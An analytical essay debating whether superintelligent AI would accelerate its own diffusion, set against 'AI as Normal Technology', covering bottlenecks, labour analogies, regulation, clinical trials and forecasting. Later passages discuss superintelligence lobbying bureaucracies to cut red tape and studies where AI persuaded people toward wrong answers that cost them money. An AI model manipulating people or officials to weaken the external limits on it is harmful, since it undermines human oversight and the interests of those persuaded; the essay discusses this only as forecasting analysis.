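# Would Superintelligence Accelerate Its Own Diffusion? A Reply to "AI as Normal Technology"

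## Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict that the large economic and social effects of artificial intelligence will take decades to arrive. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Critics at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and elsewhere reply that a capable enough AI would itself do the work that makes adoption slow, so the history of electricity is a poor guide.

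The dispute is about bottlenecks, the steps that limit how fast a whole process can go however fast the other steps become. In a keynote published in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only ever about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is finding out what customers need, planning, testing, fitting the software into other systems and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the coding time to zero and changed nothing else, a project would still take two thirds as long. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the economy works this way, with the slow steps coming after the AI laboratory has finished its work.

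### From a new model to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, adapting an older theory of how innovations spread. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process by which use increases. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion can require changes to company structures, social norms and laws.

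A legal research tool illustrates the sequence (Paul Ohm sketches the example in a 2026 review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the law site Jotwell). In the invention stage, a laboratory trains a better language model. In the innovation stage, a software company connects the model to a database of court decisions and sells the product to lawyers. In the adoption stage, one law firm buys it and its junior lawyers start using it to look up precedents. Diffusion happens over the following years if most firms do the same and change their hiring and training in the process, while courts settle who is responsible when the software makes up a citation.

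In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan lists what slows each stage: researchers cluster around the same few ideas, product reliability lags behind model capability, users face learning curves and safety worries, and organisations, laws and norms have to change. Law is one example of the gap between a model and a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Developers can measure progress on sorting requests by area of law, because that task has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of filings would change the profession far more, but that work calls for judgment on which reasonable lawyers differ.

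*Deployment*, which means making a capability available to users, happens early in this sequence and can happen overnight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people constantly mistake it for diffusion, which is a matter of how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They note that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, under 1% of its users were using them on a given day.

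The stages also feed back into one another. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the software engineer and writer Steve Newman illustrates this with a comparison from the Knight essay. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in harder conditions, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many valuable uses to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy concerns keep firms from sharing the rest, so some of the learning has to happen separately in each sector or even each firm.

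The critics' reply concerns AI far more capable than a legal research tool. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed on this definition in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of it incoherent, because people who work with AI become more capable as the AI does. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, discusses systems that fully build their own successors. Narayanan treats these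 as separate developments, none of which automatically leads to the others.

### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowest where errors do the most damage. Their main evidence is *Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 review by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The team examined 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications, including tools that help decide whether to release a defendant before trial, investigate a family for child maltreatment or grant a loan. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that most of these applications rely on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex methods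 such as random forests are rare, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are absent. They conclude that diffusion in this broad set of domains "lags decades behind innovation".

Narayanan and Kapoor's observation of a lag seems sound, but their explanation is less certain. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because nobody can foresee every condition under which a complex, opaque model will have to work. Wang and colleagues suggest a rival explanation in the 2023 review, where they argue that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. If that is right, a court that keeps its old regression may have lost very little, and the apparent lag may be a reasonable judgment that the newer method is not worth the trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for more research on why the lags occur.

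Their best-known case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, one of the largest health technology companies in the United States, released it in 2017 and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC measures how reliably a model ranks patients who have the condition above those who do not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) In 2021 outside researchers measured 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier research which found that, at the standard alert setting, the tool caught 33% of cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. One cause was a variable that recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, this in effect gave the model the physician's diagnosis, which a hospital that wants early warning does not have yet.

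This is good evidence that accuracy in testing can mislead, but it fits poorly with the claim that AI spreads slowly. Hundreds of American hospitals took up the tool within five years despite safety worries, and Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version only after the outside test and a series of news reports. The model also wasn't complex in the way the Knight essay suggests. It was a penalized logistic regression, which is closely related to the old statistical methods that the review found nearly everywhere.

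The tool's successor fits the thesis better, because the improved model still requires work from each hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. Version 2 had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but its performance varied widely between institutions and it still raised many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model locally and develop its own routines for handling alerts.

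Regulation adds to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to keep regulating new high-stakes uses as they appear, and they point to the circuit breakers regulators imposed on stock trading after the 2010 Flash Crash. They also call it a credible worry that existing rules for high-risk AI are already too onerous. Their forecast of slow diffusion in these fields therefore depends partly on what governments choose to do.

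### Factories and air traffic control

Elsewhere, AI spreads only as fast as people change how they work. A company can offer a new product free to everyone on the day it is ready, but each user then has to learn where it helps and where it fails, and rearrange their working day around it.

Organisations take longer to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but for nearly forty years afterwards electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one, left the rest as it was, and gained little. The gains came when they realised that electricity could carry power anywhere on the factory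 floor and laid out the whole factory around the production line. This required new buildings and new ways of controlling the process. It also gave workers more autonomy, which changed how firms hired and trained them.

Owners waited partly because electrification, as they first tried it, was unprofitable. The better design did not exist yet, and firms spent much of the forty years finding it through experiments across many industries. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar search. In his 2026 keynote, he compares the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers to swapping one engine for another. He expects the reorganisation of work to take decades and says it has not really begun even in software engineering. The precedent supports him to the extent that people will still do the searching, which the critics dispute.

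Some changes require more than one firm. A law firm can buy a research tool, for example, but it cannot rewrite court procedure. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that users' habits at least change predictably, if slowly, whereas coordination problems and the reform of sclerotic institutions are much more uncertain. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. This reform has stalled, unlike electrification, which was slow but did happen. Air traffic control shows that adoption can stall, but it is an extreme case and not evidence of how often this will happen. Airlines cannot switch to a rival controller of the same airspace, whereas a client can leave a law firm that works too slowly.

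Even when AI is adopted successfully, the benefits may be smaller than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition in law and scientific research is so intense that productivity gains can feed an arms race. For example, if AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, the other side needs more lawyers to respond.

### What the thesis claims

The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. In Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, a normal technology can still have very large effects, surprise people and cause some harms quickly. Narayanan says that AI is nothing like "a hammer or a toothbrush" and compares its scale to that of the industrial revolution. The guide gives the spread of AI companions and the episodes that people call "AI psychosis" as effects that surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted as imminent, had not materialised by September 2025.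 In a May 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it, so their argument about misuse relies on society's defences, not on slow diffusion. They concede that "AI as Technology" would, in an ideal world, have been the better title.

The guide states the core of the thesis: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Many steps separate a gain in capability from its effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot escape them by improving its own design. They write "should be" because they offer the thesis as a recommendation as well as a forecast. This leaves open whether a capable AI could weaken those limits by acting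 on the outside world.

So a new model, strong or weak, does not by itself test the thesis. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the Knight essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had predicted that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", not that progress would stall. They said that a breakthrough the next day should not count against them either. In November 2026, after more than a year of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), that human and organisational change would set the pace. The relevant evidence is about use, above all how quickly people hand consequential tasks to AI, and the Knight essay names the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure to watch.

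No model release could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, and they admit that many readers find it almost tautological, but they have said what would count heavily against it. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, they agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this to happen, because they think no laboratory can produce strong AGI on its own. They think building it would take long experience of the real world, which they expect to accumulate no faster than real-world events allow.

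## Could a capable AI do the work of its own adoption?

Critics of the normal technology thesis think that a capable enough AI would remove the bottlenecks to its own adoption. This claim, self-accelerating diffusion, rests on three premises:

1. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn them, fit them into their work and find uses for them.
2. A capable enough AI can do that work itself.
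3. No other limit keeps diffusion slow.

If all three premises are true, the history of electricity or computers is a poor guide to how fast such an AI would spread. The argument doesn't cover today's chatbots, so someone who thinks they are spreading slowly can still accept every step. Premise 3 depends mostly on regulation and institutions. The other two concern the work of adoption and who can do it.

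### What slowed earlier technologies

Electrification supports premise 1 fairly well, since much of the delay came from the search for a better factory layout. But the new buildings also cost money and took time to put up, however good the design was.

The slow adoption of personal computers also had several causes. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s had first waited for computers to get cheaper. Even then they used it little, because connections were slow and there were few websites. They learned as they went, but learning was only part of what held them back. The technology publisher O'Reilly, in an article endorsing the normal technology thesis, also includes economic and infrastructure factors among those that set the pace of adoption.

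Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A weaker version, that learning and reorganisation caused a large part of the delay, fits the history better. It still partly supports the critics' case, because an AI that could do this work would remove that part of the delay. How much delay remained would depend on premise 3.

### The immigrant comparison

Forecasting from history requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that the new case is supposed to resemble. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have chosen the wrong one. New technologies take decades to spread through an economy, but a skilled, entrepreneurial immigrant can find a job in weeks. Immigrants like this work out where the opportunities are and learn the rest on the job, so nobody else has to plan how to integrate them.

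Byrnes argues that an ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. An AI that could do every part of a human job would not need trained users, because it could step into an existing role. It might not need a willing employer either, because if established firms refused to adopt it, it could start a company, raise money and compete with them.

In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Byrnes defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. He says a 2025 language model would "crash and burn" if asked to run a business for years. He also complains that economists classify AI as capital, like injection-moulding machines, when this kind of AI would have more in common with labour.

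The right reference class depends on who has to adapt. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo because it couldn't do that itself. An immigrant accountant learns the firm's software and habits, and the firm changes very little. Byrnes's comparison with immigrants is better than the dynamo if an AI can adapt in the same way, but not if its users have to rearrange their work around its weaknesses.

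Byrnes has picked unusually successful immigrants, though. Many newcomers can find odd jobs within a week, but very few are soon running an important trading desk, and those few usually bring a reputation with them. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence. A labour market also has room for one extra accountant, but ten million arriving in the same year might have more trouble finding work. When a reader asked Byrnes where the demand for so much AI labour would come from, he replied that a growing human population buys more of nearly everything and also makes more of it. That is a good answer for the long run, but the population in his example grows gradually, and he expects AI labour to multiply far faster than people ever have.

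### Taking on an AI accountant

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies Byrnes's comparison to hiring. He argues that firms would find AI with human-level abilities much easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and shared files in minutes and absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. He adds that hiring people is risky, since employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. With AI, an employer could start another copy of one that had already done the job well.

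An imaginary building-supplies wholesaler has forty employees and a bookkeeper who is about to retire. The owner could buy an accounting system, hire a human accountant or take on an AI accountant that meets the definition of strong AGI.

| Cost of adoption | Accounting system | Human accountant | AI accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Staff compare products | Interviews, and the risk of a bad hire | One round of vetting covers every copy |
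| Learning | Staff learn the system | Weeks or months | Minutes, for anything in the files |
| Fitting in | Staff change how they work | She adapts to the firm | It adapts to the firm |
| Access | The owner sets permissions | The owner widens her access as trust grows | The same, perhaps more slowly |
| Liability | The firm and whoever signs the accounts | The firm and the accountant | The firm, unless the developer accepts a share |
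| Unwritten knowledge | Stays with the staff | She asks colleagues | It asks colleagues, who answer at human speed |

The AI accountant removes most of the effort of choosing, learning and fitting in. Knowledge that nobody wrote down is harder to deal with. Suppose the retiring bookkeeper knows that the firm's largest customer always pays late in December and would take his business elsewhere if anyone chased him for payment. The AI can interview her before she leaves, but she may not think to mention this, and then the issue won't come up until his payment is late in December.

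The owner could come to trust an AI more quickly than they would trust a person, because they can check how copies of it have done at hundreds of other firms. That makes a bad hire less likely, but the consequences of one are much larger because copies share their faults. A human accountant who misreads a tax rule gets one firm's return wrong, whereas an AI that misreads it could make the same mistake at every firm that uses it at once. The owner also can't sue the AI or report it to a professional body, so someone else has to agree to take responsibility for its mistakes.

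Most of these remaining obstacles also come with a human hire, and firms get through them in months. The example supports Byrnes and Patel, but only for a single job in an existing firm, and only if someone accepts the liability. An AI that takes over the bookkeeper's job is one of Narayanan's "drop-in replacements", and he expects the large gains only once firms reorganise. The critics would answer that AI workers could plan the reorganisation too, or that Byrnes's AI-founded companies would have no old structure to change. Both answers are plausible for AI this capable, but we still don't know how long the reorganisation would take, and reorganising factories around electricity took very able people decades.

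In 2025, people were still doing the work that premise 2 assigns to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers", who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, as well as farmers, use AI. Patel thinks people underrate how many of the skills in most jobs are specific to one company, and he wrote in December 2025 that AI had no robust and efficient way to pick them up. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel drew the opposite lesson, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and nobody will build a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory. He argues that human workers are valuable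 because they can learn such tasks without one.

### How fast could an AI learn a job?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a developer could build Patel's ideal worker in a laboratory and then send it to employers. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, they describe strong AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment". An accountant's ability to do her job well, for example, depends partly on the firm's records and on colleagues who answer her questions. Developers would therefore need a long feedback loop with real workplaces, like the one that took self-driving cars two decades. Ajeya Cotra separates two sources of delay in such a loop in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. Developers have to wait for the system to fail in real conditions so that it can learn from the failures, and people may not want it tested on them.

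Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, replied to the two Princeton authors in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Alexander argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He concludes that self-driving cars took twenty years because of poor data efficiency: the AI needed far more experience than a person does to learn the same thing. He sees no reason for future AI to keep this weakness, or to stop improving at the human level.

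Alexander extends the point to knowledge about society. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that progress here may require experiments on people and organisations, which society will not let AI developers scale up quickly. Alexander replies that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how data-efficient it would have to become to learn something useful from them.

A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected to the driving example. To turn right on a motorcycle, a rider first pushes the handlebars slightly to the left. Beginners do this correctly without being told, and many don't believe it when the instructor explains it afterwards. The reader suspected that beginners are applying abilities they already have to a new machine, and that some of those abilities may have evolved. If so, counting only a teenager's twenty hours of driving practice leaves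 out most of the training.

Alexander agreed that new drivers bring a lot of background to the task, but attributed it more to earlier learning than to genes. He suggested that by the thousandth task a learner is drawing on the previous 999, and that an AI that had already learned to walk in a robot body might have the same advantage in a car. The reader accepted that if this is right, AI learning times should fall towards human ones. This seems the better reading of the teenager example. The example shows that a mind with the right background can learn fast, but not how long it will take to give an AI that background. But developers would only have to provide it once, since they can copy the result into every car.

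The Knight essay suggests that there may be no single breakthrough that delivers efficient learning in every setting. It notes that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Patel partly agrees. He expects AI's ability to learn on the job to improve in steps, and thinks it may take another five to ten years to reach human level.

Data efficiency also addresses only one of Cotra's two delays. It helps an AI learn to drive sooner, but it doesn't help prove to other people that the AI drives safely. Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes an enormous number of miles to show that a new kind of driver causes fewer of them, however quickly it learned. Society lets teenagers drive after a short test because it has a century of experience with human drivers, and because a bad teenage driver is only one driver, while a fault in self-driving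 software affects the whole fleet. Alexander's argument is strongest for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, because that work needs much less of this proof.

### What each side conceded

By November 2025 the two camps had moved closer together than this exchange suggests. In the Asterisk statement, three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, they expect that when AI automates one part of a process, another part will become the bottleneck. They also expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. A footnote adds that the shift away from normal technology might begin somewhat earlier, especially if AI spends a long time matching top humans at most jobs but not yet at nearly all of them.

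Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in return that strong AGI within a decade would defeat their framework. This follows from how they expect automation to work. When AI takes over a task, people usually move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, but strong AGI would be better than people at making that move too. They added that their framework could still help if strong AGI arrived more gradually, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

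The concession is smaller than it seems, because premise 2 is almost true by definition. Strong AGI is defined by exactly the abilities needed to find a role in a firm and fit into it. But meeting that definition doesn't give the AI access to the bank account or make its colleagues answer its questions any faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own conception of strong AGI has the opposite problem. If a system counts as strong AGI only once it works well in real workplaces, much of its diffusion has to happen before it qualifies. Nobody could observe a period in which strong AGI exists but firms have not yet adopted it. To ask how long adoption takes without building the answer into the definition, one has to define the AI by what it could do and separately measure what people let it do.

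### Alexander's diffusion gap

*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) estimates the length of the diffusion gap, which it defines as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. He gives no estimates beyond ten years, because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

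So one of the best-known critics of the normal technology thesis thinks there is a 75% chance that the gap will last at least three years. Surprisingly, he also starts from the conventional reference class that Byrnes rejects. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and he halves this to ten because AI has so far spread faster. He jokes that the experts won't shout at him too hard for saying ten years, which suggests that he holds the number loosely.

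Alexander's case for a shorter gap is premise 2. A company that adopts computers needs an IT department, security specialists and custom software, and may not want to hire all those people. AGI could do their jobs, so a company might sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. The AI could even plan how to train the human staff. He thinks this consideration outweighs the others once AI becomes superintelligent.

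Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take four years to go from AGI to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, while he estimates ten years for diffusion. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading, and could speed up the rest of that spread. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project reply puts less weight on the average firm than on a few early adopters, especially the AI laboratories, where staff are skilled and little stops them from using the latest model.

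Regulation is the main reason he gives for a longer gap. He calls it "a very strong argument" and says it accounts for almost all of the chance that the gap exceeds ten years. He counters with the example of Waymo, the self-driving car company, which he estimates regulators have delayed by only about five years. He also expects AI to succeed first in jobs that need no government approval, and expects that record to lead to regulatory victories elsewhere.

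## Could AI overcome regulation and slow institutions?

Premise 3 is that no other limit keeps diffusion slow, and that must include the regulation that worries Alexander. The AI Futures Project gives three reasons for it. First, bold adopters set the pace of diffusion, because people can use AI without waiting for their institutions. Second, a few key actors matter far more than everyone else, and they will adopt early. Third, superintelligence, once it exists, will help to cut red tape.

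### Using AI without permission

Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence about high-stakes AI from courts, hospitals and other cautious institutions. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay the developer, hire IT experts and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan only has to type in a question. Alexander, who practises medicine near San Francisco, is one of a growing number of doctors there who do this.

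Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such use is less radical than it sounds. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is sensible, since even unreliable AI can catch errors. They don't expect doctors to let AI make the decisions, because of malpractice liability and professional codes.

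AI can therefore spread quickly among individuals without changing who makes decisions. A doctor can ask an AI for a second opinion on her own authority, but she can't let it prescribe unless her organisation is willing to take the risk and the law allows it.

American legal services show how much regulation can matter. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that state rules allow only licensed lawyers to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's case. More than 70% of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although responding isn't complicated. New York has a tick-box form for it, and the nonprofit Upsolve began training volunteers to help people fill it in. A federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected this help, but an appeals court found that he had applied the wrong test and threw out his order.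 An AI tool that gave the same help might run the same legal risk.

Companies that take legal risks sometimes succeed anyway. LegalZoom, which automates routine documents such as trademark filings, has faced lawsuits over the same rules since at least 2011. It has survived, though it has compensated customers, accepted conditions from a state bar and changed its business model.

Byrnes's idea of AI-founded companies faces a harder obstacle in legal services. In most American states, only lawyers can own and finance a law firm, so an AI-founded rival couldn't simply open and undercut existing firms. His argument works better in trades like building supplies, where nobody needs a licence and customers can switch.

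### A few actors who matter most

The AI Futures Project rests most of its case on three groups: the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The laboratories come first because they can use each new model to help build the next. Anthropic already delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI, though it adds that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The AI Futures Project expects this loop to produce superintelligence fairly quickly.

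On this argument, superintelligence could have large effects without spreading widely, but it wouldn't necessarily spread any faster. If the argument is right, a laboratory could have a superintelligence while the building-supplies wholesaler still hasn't replaced its bookkeeper. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about the wholesaler, but that wouldn't matter much. Government wouldn't need wide diffusion either, since one official could affect world trade by asking an AI for a tariff formula in a single session. "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers no military forecast to compare. It explicitly leaves out military AI because much of it is classified and it raises problems of its own.

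Narayanan doubts that the loop inside the laboratories will run as fast as the critics expect. In a September 2026 note, he argues that people can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise, so humans would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He also thinks the bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control.

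The software example is a fair guide to AI that is good at tasks, but less so to strong AGI, which by definition would also be good at the work between tasks. Narayanan has given a reason to doubt that the laboratories will build strong AGI soon, but not to expect a bottleneck if they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence even if it ran without people, because the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system. This is why they barely discussed it in the Knight essay, while Alexander treats it as central to the disagreement. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan adds that the term covers very different achievements. They range from an AI trying many small changes to its own design and keeping the ones that work, which developers have automated for years, to an AI replacing the creativity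 of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

"AI as Normal Technology" admits that its forecast is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. But if no improvement in design could affect the external limits, recursive self-improvement should hardly change the forecast. The most natural explanation for the admission is uncertainty about which limits are external.

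### Speeding up the wrong step

This table illustrates why external limits matter. It lists the years that one new drug needs, and all the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Design | Trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Design and review ten times faster | 0.3 | 6 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| The same, with one-year trials | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

An AI that makes two of the three steps ten times faster saves only about a third of the time. Making those two steps instant would save less than five months more. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the economy is like this, because earlier technologies have already sped up the steps that were easy to speed up. The remaining steps tend to depend on regulation or some other outside constraint.

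In an interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs, which is roughly the bottom row. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well improve on that. But researchers testing a good drug still have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to take its course.

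Researchers can already predict quite well which drugs will work for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Tests on rats are so informative that about 84% of the final large trials succeed, compared with an average of 58% across all diseases. Those trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and it takes that long to record enough of them. Each trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development.

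This supports Narayanan on speed, but the number of drugs that succeed also matters. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Each drug would take as long as before to reach patients, but patients would still be much better off.

The critics answer that a superintelligence would change the trials too. It might, for example, find a marker in the blood that shows within months whether a drug will prevent fractures years later. Trials that use such a marker, called a surrogate endpoint, can be much shorter, but regulators have to accept the marker first. The effort to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process, not on the science.

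An AI could do some of that work, such as analysing the data and drafting the submission. The companies that hold the data would still have to share it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to accept the result. An ethics board must also approve each trial, and the patients must consent. Governments can remove some of these steps without AI. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that these trials start about twice as fast as in the United States. If one country eased its rules for AI-designed drugs and the drugs worked, other countries would be under pressure to do the same.

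Sometimes every step of a process speeds up and nobody gains much. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but digitisation also brought far more documents to search, and lawyers used the volume to drive up their opponents' costs. Curl and colleagues report that large companies' average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though they say the evidence is too thin to prove that digitisation caused the increase. They also expect judges to become the last bottleneck, because many more AI-written filings would slow them down or lead them to delegate more to assistants.

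Science may have a similar problem. *Could AI slow science?*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, questions the common view that AI will greatly speed up research. Narayanan says that individual researchers are producing more while science as a whole, by most measures, advances more slowly. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, attributes a new bottleneck to AI-generated papers, which people have to check rigorously.

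These arms races are a reason to expect smaller benefits, but not slower diffusion. Two competing law firms will both adopt AI as quickly as they can. A superintelligence could presumably also judge the cases and check the papers, but people would have to agree to accept its verdicts.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The AI Futures Project suggests that laboratories could use a superintelligence for "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". This is the critics' best reply to the point about external limits, because an AI that can't get around a drug law by improving its own design might still persuade people to change the law.

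How well this would work depends partly on how far AI can surpass people at predicting events and persuading others. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable because the events are partly random, and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

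Recent results weaken the forecasting prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, which is statistically a tie. A year earlier they had won by 20 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) no longer found a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Its human forecasts date from 2024, though, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When he wrote in August, a bot was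 leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the contest results support his revised view.

A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. We should see a tie if both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, but we would also see one for a season or two if AI were on its way to surpassing them. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in Wilson's comparison, so AI has not yet surpassed the best professionals.

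The prediction could become hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use AI as a tool, so better AI would improve both sides of the comparison between people and AI. For example, a forecaster who copies the best bot will always tie with it. A better test is whether people using the bot do better than the bot alone, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is hardly true in chess any more.

Persuasion matters more for changing rules, but the evidence on it is weaker. The Knight essay objects that participants in most experiments are asked to give up little or nothing. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that the model usually out-argued human debaters when it had some personal details about its opponent, but participants gave up nothing by changing their minds. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to meeting the objection in *Large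 Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants could earn money for correct quiz answers while a person or an AI model tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer. The AI was more persuasive even when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the participants money.

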